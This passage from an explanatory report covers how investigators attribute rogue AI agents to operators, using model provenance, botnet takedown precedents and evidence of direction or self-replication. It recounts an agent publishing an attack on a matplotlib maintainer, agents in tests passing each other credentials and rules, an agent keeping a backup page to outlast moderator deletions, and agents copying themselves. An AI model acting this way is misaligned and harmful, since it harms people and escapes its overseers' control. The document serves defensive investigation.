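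The right comparison is with people who could plausibly have done this, most of whom also use popular open models. If the investigator instead used the general public, of whom perhaps one in a thousand runs this model, the ratio would be 600 and the suspicion would rise to 86%. The same calculation would make every other intruder who uses the model look just as guilty.

### How widely open models spread

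*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942.1 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face by March 2026, including 153.6 million in February. A popular new model spreads within days. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the first weeks after its release on 4 September 2026.

Lambert and Brand's figures count every request for a model's files, not the number of people who download it. Automated software tests inflate them, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines is counted only once. The figures also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, over three times Lambert and Brand's February rate. On either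 count, there are far too many downloaders to treat as a list of suspects.

People also modify and republish the models they download. 凤凰网 reports that by December 2026 more than 170,000 models on Hugging Face were derivatives of Qwen. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, says the number was growing by 180 to 210 a day. One of the largest sources of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or easily trainable form. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, and individuals and small groups concentrated on compressing, adapting and redistributing existing models. An operator may therefore have obtained a model without ever visiting the original developer's page.

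An agent's use of a Chinese model is also weak evidence that its operator is Chinese. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion.

An obscure model is more informative about who operates the agent. The same report finds that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. If the agent runs on one of these, the account that published it is an obvious place to start, since its owner may be one of the few users. But some unpopular models are exact copies of popular ones under another name, so the investigator should first check that the weights aren't copied from a popular model.

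### The release of Mirai's source code

Investigators of botnets (networks of hijacked machines under common control) have faced a similar loss of evidence. The Mirai program took over cameras, video recorders and routers by trying their factory passwords. In September 2016, a Mirai botnet flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 620 gigabits of traffic a second. Few people had Mirai's source code then, so a copy on someone's computer would have been strong evidence that they had written the program or worked with those who had.

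On 30 September 2016, a user called Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. KrebsOnSecurity's *Source Code for IoT Botnet Mirai Released* (2016) calls the motive an open question, but notes that malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close. If the police then search their homes, the authors are no longer the only people who have it. Anna-senpai mentioned the growing attention to Internet of Things devices when explaining the release.

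Other people soon used the code. Two months later, a modified version of Mirai disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. A German court convicted Daniel Kaye, a British man who had not written the original, for the attack. Anyone who had recognised Mirai and assumed that its writers were responsible would have accused the wrong people. Investigators eventually found the people who wrote Mirai through other evidence.

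Even after the release, a copy of the code that someone provably had before 30 September still pointed to the authors or their associates. Similarly, an agent that ran on GLM-5.3 in August 2026, before the weights were public, would point to the model's developer, an early tester or a customer of a hosted version.

Weights give investigators fewer clues than Mirai did. Anyone who reused Mirai had to put their control server's address into the program, so each working copy contained a clue to its operator. An unmodified weights file contains no such address. The equivalent settings are in the harness, which may be on a machine the victim can't search.

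### What model hubs record

A hub is a site where developers publish models and others download them. Hugging Face, the largest, seems to keep little that would identify a downloader. It doesn't log which user downloads which model, for privacy reasons, according to an undated reply, apparently from the company, in James's forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a newer service that gives publishers on its top plan a log of individual requests with identities removed.

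The hub's servers see downloaders' network addresses. Hugging Face uses them to avoid counting one person's download of a dataset several times within five minutes, according to its *Datasets Download Stats* page. It is unclear whether the site keeps them longer. The addresses would be nearly useless for a popular model, but worth requesting quickly for one with 40 downloads.

Some developers "gate" their models. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must then share a username and email address with the developer before they can download the files, and the developer can export a list of the people it has accepted. The list is only as reliable as the email addresses, and it is no longer a guide to who is running the model once somebody republishes the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone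 had posted the weights publicly.

Hubs also have an optional field for naming the model that a new one derives from. This can help an investigator trace an unfamiliar model, but nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the field filled in for only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models. Even automated tracing relies heavily on what uploaders write. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) retested a method that predicts a model's parent from its links to other items on the hub. On a scale where 1 means always ranking the true parent first, the method scored 0.549. Putting any model named in the new model's description at the top of the ranking raised the score to 0.831. But an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the name out or give a false one.

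The model may have been uploaded by another agent, whose operator the investigator would also have to find. 凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026.

### Distillation and merging

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The new model picks up some of the older one's habits, and sometimes its name, but none of its weights. The writing style may therefore point to a different developer than the weights on the disk do. An investigator who has only the log might ask Anthropic about an agent that writes like Claude when the operator is running an imitation on their own hardware. If Anthropic finds no matching account, an imitation becomes more likely.

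This matters in practice because people distil closed models without the developers' permission. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attempts may be simple to stop, but buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent. If someone builds an imitation from bought conversations, the developer may have no account record of that person.

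Merging and repeated modification also obscure a model's ancestry. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that people had already modified at least twice. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares samples of weights to try to identify which models went into a merge. The tool can decline to give a verdict because it is designed to risk missing a relationship rather than make a false accusation. The same priority is sensible when attributing an agent to an operator.

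A merge of several models can do more to narrow down its source than the original models can. There are about 166 million ways to pick three of 1,000 popular models, and the proportions can vary too. If the same unusual merge turns up on two victims' machines, the same person or group probably supplied both copies. The match doesn't identify that person or group, and it is much weaker evidence of a shared source if the merge is available to download.

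### What still identifies the operator

A model's identity is weaker evidence of who operates an agent when anyone can download the model, but most of the other evidence is unaffected. The agent's instructions, memory files and credentials may still lead to its operator. In Acronis' BOSSAI case, for example, switching to locally run models did not hide the rest of the infrastructure.

An operator who doesn't pay for access to a model has to find the computing power to run it, and the amount depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few hobbyists own those, and a company that rents them out will have a customer record and probably a record of payment. A model with 27 billion weights, such as Alibaba's popular Qwen3.8-27B, takes up only about 13.5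 gigabytes after the same compression and can run on a good gaming PC, so the hardware requirement hardly narrows the search. If the operator runs the model on hijacked machines, the requirement doesn't narrow the search at all, whatever the model's size.

Private modifications are useful evidence because two people who train the same model separately almost never end up with identical weights. If the file on the library's server matches one on a suspect's computer, one is almost certainly a copy of the other, or both are copies of a third. When someone trains a model further, common software often records where it loaded the original from in a file beside the weights, and that path may include a username. Anyone can edit this record, but many people don't know it exists.

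### Could developers of open models keep useful provenance?

Developers and hubs could keep better records of a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who changed it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints to fill in missing records, which could support an "AI bill of materials" listing a model's origins. A hub could fingerprint every upload and label the result, so that its records would not depend entirely on the uploader's honesty. A developer could also give each approved recipient a slightly different copy of the weights. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked version of Miqu carried a watermark, which suggests marking copies is practical when there are only a few customers.

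The main objection is that all these records describe the model, but the investigator needs to know who is running it. If a recipient leaks a marked copy and thousands of people download it, the mark identifies the leaker, not the operator. Further training or merging may also remove the mark. Marking each copy differently would also prevent honest users from comparing hashes to check that their copy is genuine, since no two files would have the same hash.

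Records that would help identify an operator may also conflict with the reasons for publishing weights. Mozilla praises projects such as a Māori broadcaster's speech models and a crop-disease detector that works on a phone without a signal, and says their makers did not have to ask anyone's permission. A register of everyone who downloads a model would take away some of that freedom and expose people with good reasons for privacy. A criminal could still avoid being identified by signing up with a false name or getting a copy from someone else.

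Tracking who has a model is easiest to justify when few people have it. A developer that shares weights with 20 testers should know who they are and mark each copy, because a match would leave a short list of people to question. For a model with hundreds of thousands of downloads, checks on ancestry would still help investigators recognise a renamed or modified copy, but a register of downloaders would intrude on many people and seldom lead to the operator.

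## Taking over the control channel: methods and lessons from botnets

The control channel that carries a directed agent's orders can be a better lead than the model, because anyone can download the same model but the orders come from a particular place. Most of the experience in taking over such channels comes from botnets. Investigators cut off the person giving the orders and make the hijacked machines report to a sinkhole, a server they run in the controller's place. According to DomainTools, a sinkhole usually just records the address of each machine that connects and sends it no instructions.

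A sinkhole produces a list of victims. The operator has no reason to connect to it, so investigators normally have to identify the operator from other evidence.

### How a machine finds its controller

| Where the machine looks | How investigators take over | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed network address | They seize the server, or rent the address if it is free | The program may know a second address |
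| A fixed domain name | They get the registrar to point the name at a sinkhole | The registration may lapse, and someone else may buy the name |
| New domain names every day | They work out the names in advance and register or block them | One missed name can give the operator control again |
| Other infected machines | They feed the machines false lists of neighbours | The machines may have a backup route |

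In the third design, the program contains a formula that turns the date into a list of meaningless domain names. The operator uses the same formula, registers one of the names and waits for the machines to try it. Investigators who extract the formula from the program can calculate the names for any future day.

Each machine in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a list of other infected machines and exchanges orders and updated lists with them. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes how investigators poisoned these lists in a botnet of 50,000 to 75,000 machines. They spread a specially made list until the machines could contact only the sinkhole.

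Investigators who take over a channel can't always send orders through it, because some programs check every order for a digital signature that only the operator has the key to make. Investigators can still keep the operator out, but they must do so for as long as the infected machines exist. For example, the domain ugnazi.com was taken down, but its attacker regained it five years later, in 2017.

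### Conficker kept running without its makers

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how security companies, academics and the organisations that run domain names worked together against it. Conficker's first version generated 250 domain names a day and tried them every three hours. The volunteers set out to register the names first. At ordinary prices this would have cost thousands of dollars a day, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), but ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees.

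The makers responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 domain endings, mostly those of individual countries. Each machine tried 500 of them a day, so about 1% of the machines would find a single registered name that day, and about 63% would find at least one of 100. To be sure of keeping the makers out, the volunteers had to block all 50,000 names each day.

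The volunteers had already mistakenly left two domain names from the earlier, shorter lists unregistered in March, which let some machines download the new version. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. In April the botnet's makers used a new peer-to-peer link to install a fake antivirus program, set to remove itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group found no sign of new versions or instructions after that. Its interviewees could not tell whether the volunteers had locked the makers out, the publicity had scared them off, or the makers were waiting for a buyer.

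The worm remained active without them. In late 2009, the sinkholes recorded about 6 million addresses, which the working group estimated to represent 5 to 13 million computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole logs up to September 2014 and found nearly a million machines still infected. In the median country, infections fell by about 37% each year after the peak. Countries with national clean-up programmes did no better than others.

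Counting the addresses in sinkhole logs can easily give the wrong number of machines. The Conficker logs contain 223 million different addresses for 2009 alone, far more than the number of infected computers. A German home connection typically got a new address every day, while a Dutch one might keep the same address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but makes countries easier to compare. Address counts can also be too low, because many machines behind one office connection look like a single machine.

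None of this revealed who had made Conficker. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, apparently to avoid infecting computers in Ukraine, and some analysts concluded that the author lived there and wanted to avoid breaking local law. That is a reasonable guess, but an author living elsewhere could easily have added the check to mislead investigators. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. In 2011, police arrested several people associated with the $72 million fake antivirus business. The Rendon Group suspected that Conficker's author had merely rented the botnet to such a business, so the people arrested may have been only the author's customers.

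The volunteers had little legal authority, so they relied on the registries, the organisations that manage each domain ending, to block names voluntarily. Most agreed, but some wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, and a few said the request would break their countries' rules. The formula sometimes produced names of real websites, including one that belonged to Southwest Airlines. The group also took some legitimate sites offline by mistake and had to restore them. It did not try to send commands to the infected machines.

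### GameOver Zeus had a named operator and several backup routes

GameOver Zeus was a botnet that criminals used to steal from bank accounts. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) puts individual losses at between $10,000 and $6.9 million. The botnet's machines normally communicated with each other, and some relayed data to the criminals' servers. If a machine lost touch with the others, it fell back on generated domain names.

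Researchers had attacked the peer-to-peer network before and failed. One of them told Krebs on Security (2014) that in the first attempt they had not known about the relay layer, which still let the machines reach their controllers. They had studied the botnet for two and a half years by the time the operation succeeded in the spring of 2014.

The operation attacked every route at once so that the gang could not use one to repair another. Slides by the UK's National Crime Agency (2014) list the steps. Industry researchers disrupted the peer-to-peer network, and police seized servers in 11 countries. Under court orders, registries sent some of the generated domain names to a sinkhole, and US internet providers blocked access to those ending in .ru. Blocking was necessary because an American court could not give orders to the Russian registry.

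The US government used civil and criminal law together against the Gameover Zeus botnet. CrowdStrike says that its technical work supported a temporary restraining order, a civil court order that can take effect before a full hearing. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* announced criminal charges against an administrator of the botnet. *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* (Lemos, 2014) reports that prosecutors named him as Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian.

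Investigators had identified Bogachev through an email address, not through the sinkhole. The address was linked to a British server that ran the gang's websites and to Russian social media accounts in his real name. An email address can be stolen or borrowed, so the link to the gang's server made this one valuable. Bogachev stayed in Russia, and the case shows that investigators can identify an operator and break his network without being able to arrest him.

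Krebs on Security (2014) reported in July that somebody had released a new version of the program while the original botnet remained locked down. According to the researcher quoted there, whoever did this was trying to rebuild the botnet from scratch. This was good evidence that the gang had lost control, since it would hardly have started over if it could still reach hundreds of thousands of infected machines. The takeover still needed maintenance, and a year later Asghari and colleagues described it as more of a tug of war than a final victory.

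### Mirai's authors and their business rivals

After Mirai's source code was released, the program could no longer help identify its authors, and a sinkhole would have revealed only the infected cameras and routers. The journalist Brian Krebs found the authors by looking at who benefited from the attacks.

Before Mirai, similar botnets had attacked companies that hosted the game Minecraft and firms that protected those companies from floods of traffic. Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and Josiah White ran a small protection firm, so attacks on its rivals' customers could bring them business. Krebs then found that the programming skills Anna-senpai listed on a hacking forum closely matched those on Jha's LinkedIn page. He also found another of Jha's handles on a site for anime fans, where *Mirai Nikki* was among the series Jha had watched.

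Many programmers have the same skills and *Mirai Nikki* has many fans, so it helped that the business dispute had narrowed the suspects to a few people before Krebs compared the handles. He named Jha in January 2017. The FBI used legal process to obtain account records. In December 2017, Jha, White and a third man, Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in a federal court in Alaska, which is much stronger evidence than anything Krebs published.

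Mirai also depended heavily on its operators. It ran only in a device's memory, so a restart removed it. Infected devices searched for new victims but reported them to the operators' server, which then infected them. If an operator left and the server shut down, the botnet would shrink as people restarted their devices. Someone is therefore almost certainly maintaining a Mirai botnet that keeps its size for months.

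Mozi, another botnet of household devices, is different because every infected device carries a copy of the program and can pass it on. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps the makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed the program. Yet in *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. The median infection lasted only about ten hours, so devices were constantly catching it again.

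Mohammed and colleagues saw the same five versions of Mozi and the same five sets of instructions throughout their study. The newest security flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022. Although the botnet's size would have suggested that someone was in control, this is good evidence that nobody was, because an active operator would have had reasons to change something.

### PlugX answered to an address that cost $7

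PlugX is a program for controlling other people's Windows computers, and several groups linked to Chinese intelligence have used it. One version, from about 2020, copies itself onto flash drives. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) explain how their company, the French security firm Sekoia, took over one of that version's four known control servers. They scanned the server's fixed network address in September 2023, found nothing running there, and obtained the address for $7. Their new server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

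In six months, more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server. Only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on a given day, which is a better guide to the size of the botnet. TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* notes that PlugX doesn't give each machine an identifier that would let Sekoia correct the count.

The empty address showed that control had lapsed, because an operator who still wanted these machines would be very unlikely to give up a $7 address that they all depended on. Sekoia did not know the status of the other three control servers, so this conclusion applies only to the machines that reported to the first.

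Aimé and Meslay learned little about the operator from the sinkhole data. They wondered whether the infections followed Chinese investments in ports and railways, but found this hard to determine because China invests almost everywhere and the worm had been spreading for years. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* attributes the version to Mustang Panda, a group that the FBI believes is paid by the Chinese government. It cites a multi-year investigation but gives few details of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

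Sekoia could send commands to infected computers as well as listen to them, because PlugX doesn't verify who sends its commands. One command makes PlugX delete itself. The server could clean any infected computer with the same single reply, but any infected flash drive would infect the computer again. Sekoia also wrote a program that would clean a flash drive if one was plugged in. This was much more intrusive, since it moved the owner's files and deleted data that PlugX had copied to the drive.

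Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. According to The Record, each country could supply a list of networks it was willing to have cleaned, and Sekoia would give that country access for three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the logs, 22 were interested in removal and ten went ahead, mostly with the simple command. The campaign sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address. Some addresses probably had several infected machines behind them, and some machines were probably reinfected.

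In the United States, the FBI needed a warrant. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Until December 2016, judges could usually authorise searches only in their own districts. The FBI relied on the same rule in 2021 to remove intruders' access tools from Microsoft Exchange servers, according to an affidavit published by the Justice Department (2021).

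In the PlugX case, French police gave the FBI access to the server. When an infected machine checked in, the FBI asked for its network address and, if the machine was in the United States, sent the delete command. The warrants didn't allow the FBI to collect the owners' files. The Justice Department reported nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, and said about 4,258 computers and networks were cleaned. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though many of them probably belonged to the same machines.

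### Should anyone send commands to other people's machines?

The main argument for removal is that an abandoned botnet can get a new operator. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who took over the PlugX server, or could intercept its traffic, could send any command to the infected machines. A criminal could have taken over the server for the same $7. A sinkhole prevents this only while its owners keep it running, whereas deletion removes the program.

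Asking owners to clean up their own machines works poorly, because most don't know about the infection. Clean-up would often help them in other ways too, since a machine with one old infection is likely to have weaknesses that let in another. When Asghari and colleagues compared sinkhole logs from late 2014, about 15% of the IP addresses with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker logs. That figure may be inflated because machines change addresses, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%.

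The objection that owners didn't consent is serious. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports that the FBI gave owners no warning because the hackers might then have altered the malware. That reason seems fairly weak for machines that took their orders from a server already under French control, although the hackers might have had another way in. A commenter on Schneier on Security argued that only an emergency could justify such an operation, and that malware that had been around for years wasn't one. Another replied that cutting infected computers off the internet would be worse, since the owners would lose their connection and still have the malware.

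Deleting the program also risks damaging computers. The FBI tested the delete command and found that it left legitimate files alone, but a test can't cover every old computer attached to a factory machine or a hospital scanner. Location is another problem, because a computer that appears to be in one country may be connecting from another through a satellite link or private network. Deletion can destroy evidence that an owner later needs to find out what the intruder took, and the warrant didn't allow the FBI to keep copies of the program's files.

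The PlugX command was easier to justify than most because it was built into the malware, did one thing and left other files alone. The flash-drive cleaner would have needed a much stronger justification. A court or another public authority should decide whether to use either one. A victim who sent such commands privately would probably be breaking the same laws as the intruder.

### What carries over to agents

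The first step is much the same for an agent. An investigator looks in the harness's settings to find where the agent gets its instructions. If this is a rented server or a domain name, a court can order its seizure, and other copies of the agent may then report to a sinkhole. The library's administrator could give the address to the police or a response firm, who might find that dozens of other organisations have the same agent.

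The channel will often be an account on a public service instead, as in Unit 42's case, where the operator gave orders over Telegram. Investigators can't redirect all of Telegram's traffic to a sinkhole, so they need the company to suspend the account and hand over its records.

Agents can also change channels in ways that nobody programmed. Defenders could calculate Conficker's domain names months ahead because the formula was fixed, but no such formula exists for an agent that can leave messages on any website it can edit. On the German wiki, for example, one agent made a backup page to outlast the moderator's deletions. Closing all known routes together, the lesson of GameOver Zeus, is therefore even more important with agents.

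Cutting off an agent's orders may not stop it. Conficker did little except spread while it waited for instructions, but an agent with a broad task can keep working for days without hearing from its operator. Taking over its channel would block new orders, but the agent could keep following the ones it already had. The takeover could also make matters worse by cutting off the only person able to stop the agent.

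A removal command is also much less predictable when sent to an AI agent than to ordinary malware. The FBI could test the PlugX command because every copy would respond in the same way. Investigators who control an agent's channel could tell it to stop and delete itself, but one copy might comply, another might ignore the message as a trick, and a third might delete the wrong files. A judge would have trouble approving a list of exact changes, as in the PlugX warrants, if nobody could predict what the agent would do. Stopping the harness with ordinary software would be safer, but that requires access to the machine.

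Agents that use a hosted model have a weakness that botnets lack, because they have to contact the model's host before each new decision. A machine infected with Conficker checked for commands every three hours. If the host cancels the agent's key, the agent stops within seconds or minutes, wherever its commands are running and whether or not anyone is directing it. The host doesn't need to send anything to the victims' machines, so most objections to remote removal don't apply.

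The best-known interventions against malicious agents in 2025 and 2026 were account closures by AI providers. Anthropic closed the accounts of the group it calls GTG-1002 as it found them, and OpenAI disabled an account that it linked to the Zhuhai operator. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no public case of a court ordering the takeover of an agent fleet's control channel. Closing accounts is quick, but an operator can open new ones or steal another key. The Zhuhai operator's agent also didn't depend on the OpenAI account, because it used DeepSeek.

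If the agents run open-weight models on hijacked machines, no provider can switch them off. The closest precedent is the Mozi botnet, in which 710 long-lived devices appeared at some point in the neighbour lists of about 97% of the others. Mohammed and colleagues suggest targeting these devices. An agent worm like the one Guan and colleagues demonstrated might have a similar weak point in the machines that run the model for the others. Disconnecting those machines could stop many copies at once, but this would work less well as smaller models improve, because more infected machines could run their own.

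## Deciding whether the agent is directed, abandoned or spreading by itself

Before choosing a remedy, investigators have to judge whether anyone still controls the agent and, separately, whether it is copying itself. Taking over a control channel stops an operator only if the operator still uses it. If nobody does, the investigators gain control of an unused server while the agent carries on with its last task.

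### Signs that someone is in control

Activity alone is poor evidence of an operator, because an abandoned agent can be as active as a directed one. Changes that neither the agent nor its scheduled jobs would have made are better evidence.

| Observation | If the agent is directed | If the agent is abandoned | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | They arrive from time to time | None arrive from a person | Another agent or a scheduled job wrote them |
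| Changed configuration | Edits follow a login from outside | Only the agent edits its files | An automatic update |
| Paid bills | Usually paid | Paid until the card expires or the credit runs out | Automatic payment, or a stolen key that charges someone else |
| Renewed keys | Someone replaces keys that expire or stop working | Keys lapse and the agent stalls | Automatic renewal |
| Collected results | Someone downloads or reads them | They pile up | A backup program or search engine opened the files |
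| Reaction to a blocked channel | Someone opens a new one | The agent retries, stalls or carries on | The harness switched to a backup route by itself |

New instructions are good evidence that a person is directing an agent only if the investigator knows who wrote them. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, agents from separate runs left each other instructions and credentials in a shared code repository, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. One agent wrote rules for the rest about sharing solutions. Anyone who saw only the instructions might have concluded that a person was managing the group.

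Paid bills are weak evidence that someone still directs the agent, since a card can be charged long after its owner has lost interest. In the library's case they would be no evidence, because the design studio pays for whoever uses its leaked key. A failed payment that somebody then fixes with a new card is much stronger evidence than a year of successful payments. Similarly, if a key expires on Friday and a new one is in place on Monday, the company that issued the new key can check whether someone logged in to request it.

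Blocking the channel is the only test in the table that investigators can run themselves. The block may warn the operator, so investigators should copy the evidence first. They also have to wait long enough for an operator to notice the block. If an operator checks on the agent at random times, once a week on average, the chance of no check in the first three days is e^(−3/7), or about 65%, so three days without a response are only weak evidence that nobody is directing the agent. Over 30 days, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

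### A worked example

Suppose a company that rents out servers finds an agent on one of them, and the customer renting it doesn't answer emails. From earlier cases, the company estimates a 70% chance that the agent is directed and a 30% chance that it is abandoned. All the figures in this example are invented. The company then finds three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if directed | Probability if abandoned | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is directed |
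|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 70% |
| No instructions for 30 days | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 20% |
| Model bill paid last week | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Configuration changed yesterday by an outside login | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 95% |

The company first multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of seeing the first piece of evidence if that explanation is true. This gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "directed" and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for "abandoned". The chance that the agent is directed is now 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.285), or about 20%. The company repeats this for the other two pieces of evidence, starting each time from the previous result.

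The login changes the estimate most, and the size of that change depends on the figure of 0.01, which nobody has measured. A technician or a maintenance tool might also log in to an abandoned server. If that happens 5% of the time instead of 1%, the final probability that the agent is directed drops from 95% to 80%, and at 10% it drops to 66%. The starting estimate matters less here. If the company had started with a 30% chance that the agent was directed, it would still have ended at 78%.

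The figure for silence is just as uncertain. A 10% chance of no instructions in 30 days fits an operator who sends them at random, about once every 13 days on average. Many operators may send them less often, or use a channel that the company can't see. If the true figure is 50%, the silence lowers the chance that someone is directing the agent only to 55%, not 20%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the agent is directed. This is often false. Suppose the company also learns that the customer paid the server rent last week with the same card as the model bill. Counting this payment as separate evidence raises the chance that the agent is directed from 40% to 64%. But one automatic arrangement may have made both payments, in which case the second adds nothing and the chance should stay at 40%.

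Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the evidence when the pieces depend on each other. An operator who steers an agent by editing its files has little reason to send it messages. If such an agent has gone a month without messages, the probability of an outside login that edits those files is higher than 0.3. The company can avoid some of these errors by grouping evidence that has a common cause and estimating one probability for each group.

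The company should probably spend less time on the arithmetic and more on finding out who logged in yesterday. A thief who found the server unattended could have logged in, just as anybody could have obtained the lapsed PlugX address. In that case, someone other than the person who set up the agent would be directing it.

### MJ Rathbun, an agent left largely to itself

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, turned the change down. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh (Willison, 2026), and nobody knew who was running the agent.

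In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh uses public GitHub records to show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack about eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The activity pattern is good evidence that no person was doing the work by hand, but it doesn't rule out that someone ordered the attack. The operator could have done so with one short message, and the rest of the activity would have looked the same.

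He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day. The pattern seemed to reflect when American users were active, because much of the agent's activity was in response to other people. An investigator who used the pattern to infer the operator's time zone could easily have got it wrong.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a social experiment. According to the statement, which The Shamblog quotes, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it "you should act more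 professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

If this account is true, the agent was directed, but only barely, and the attack was unintended activity. The operator of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face intrusion likewise had not asked for what they did. Shambaugh could not have seen most of the signs in the table. The operator followed the agent's work by reading its public blog, so collecting the results looked like an ordinary page visit. The agent could also edit the file that defined its personality, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared in it. A change to that file would therefore have been weak evidence that a person was involved.

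The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. One of those companies might have seen no requests for days and assumed the agent was abandoned when it was using a competitor's model.

After the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The operator's statement contains spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes of a word processor, while the agent's posts use plain apostrophes. This supports the first explanation because it suggests that the operator and the agent wrote separately, but the operator could still have ordered the attack. Shambaugh also thought that no operator was present, because the attack stayed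 online after the agent apologised. The operator, however, claimed to have been present and done very little.

Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems reasonable, though it relies heavily on the account of an anonymous person who has a reason to play down their part. The messages between the operator and the agent would be much better evidence, but he had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub.

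The agent also wrote in a comment that its operator had told it, after the attack, not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. In the same comment, it suggested that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment. The operator later described a similar message in different words, so the comment seems to have been partly right, but relying on it without that confirmation would have been a mistake.

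Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and post it from one of the agent's accounts. This is an easy way to check who controls an account, and it works even if the claimant stays anonymous. But this agent replied to strangers, so an impostor might have got it to post the key. A safer test would be to ask the claimant to stop the agent completely between two times that the investigator chooses.

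### Building a family tree of copies

To find out whether an agent is spreading by itself, investigators can work out which copy came from which. Scholars do this with handwritten manuscripts, because a scribe's mistake usually passes into every later copy made from that manuscript. Three kinds of evidence help with agents:

1. **Start times.** A parent has to be running before its child starts. Machines' clocks often disagree, so the investigator should correct them first.
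2. **Keys.** A copy can pass on only the keys it has. If a password from the second machine turns up on the third, the third copy may well have come from the second.
3. **File differences.** If two copies share an unusual line in their notes that the others lack, they probably have a common ancestor that wrote it.

Suppose the library's administrator finds four copies:

| Copy | Started | Keys in its files | Change to its notes | Record of what started it |
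|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday 02:10 | The studio's key | None | A login from the rented machine abroad |
| B | Monday 03:05 | The studio's key and the catalogue password | "Skip the printers" | A process belonging to A |
| C | Monday 04:00 | The studio's key and the catalogue password | "Skip the printers", plus a list of branches | A process belonging to B |
| D | Thursday 14:20 | The studio's key | None | A login from the rented machine abroad |

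A started B, and B started C, so the agent started at least two copies by itself. D has neither the catalogue password nor the remark about printers, so it probably did not come from B or C. A could in principle have started D, but the login record points to the rented machine. Either a person or another copy on that machine may have started A and D. Investigators would need the machine's records to find out, and those records might also reveal a family of copies older than any in the library.

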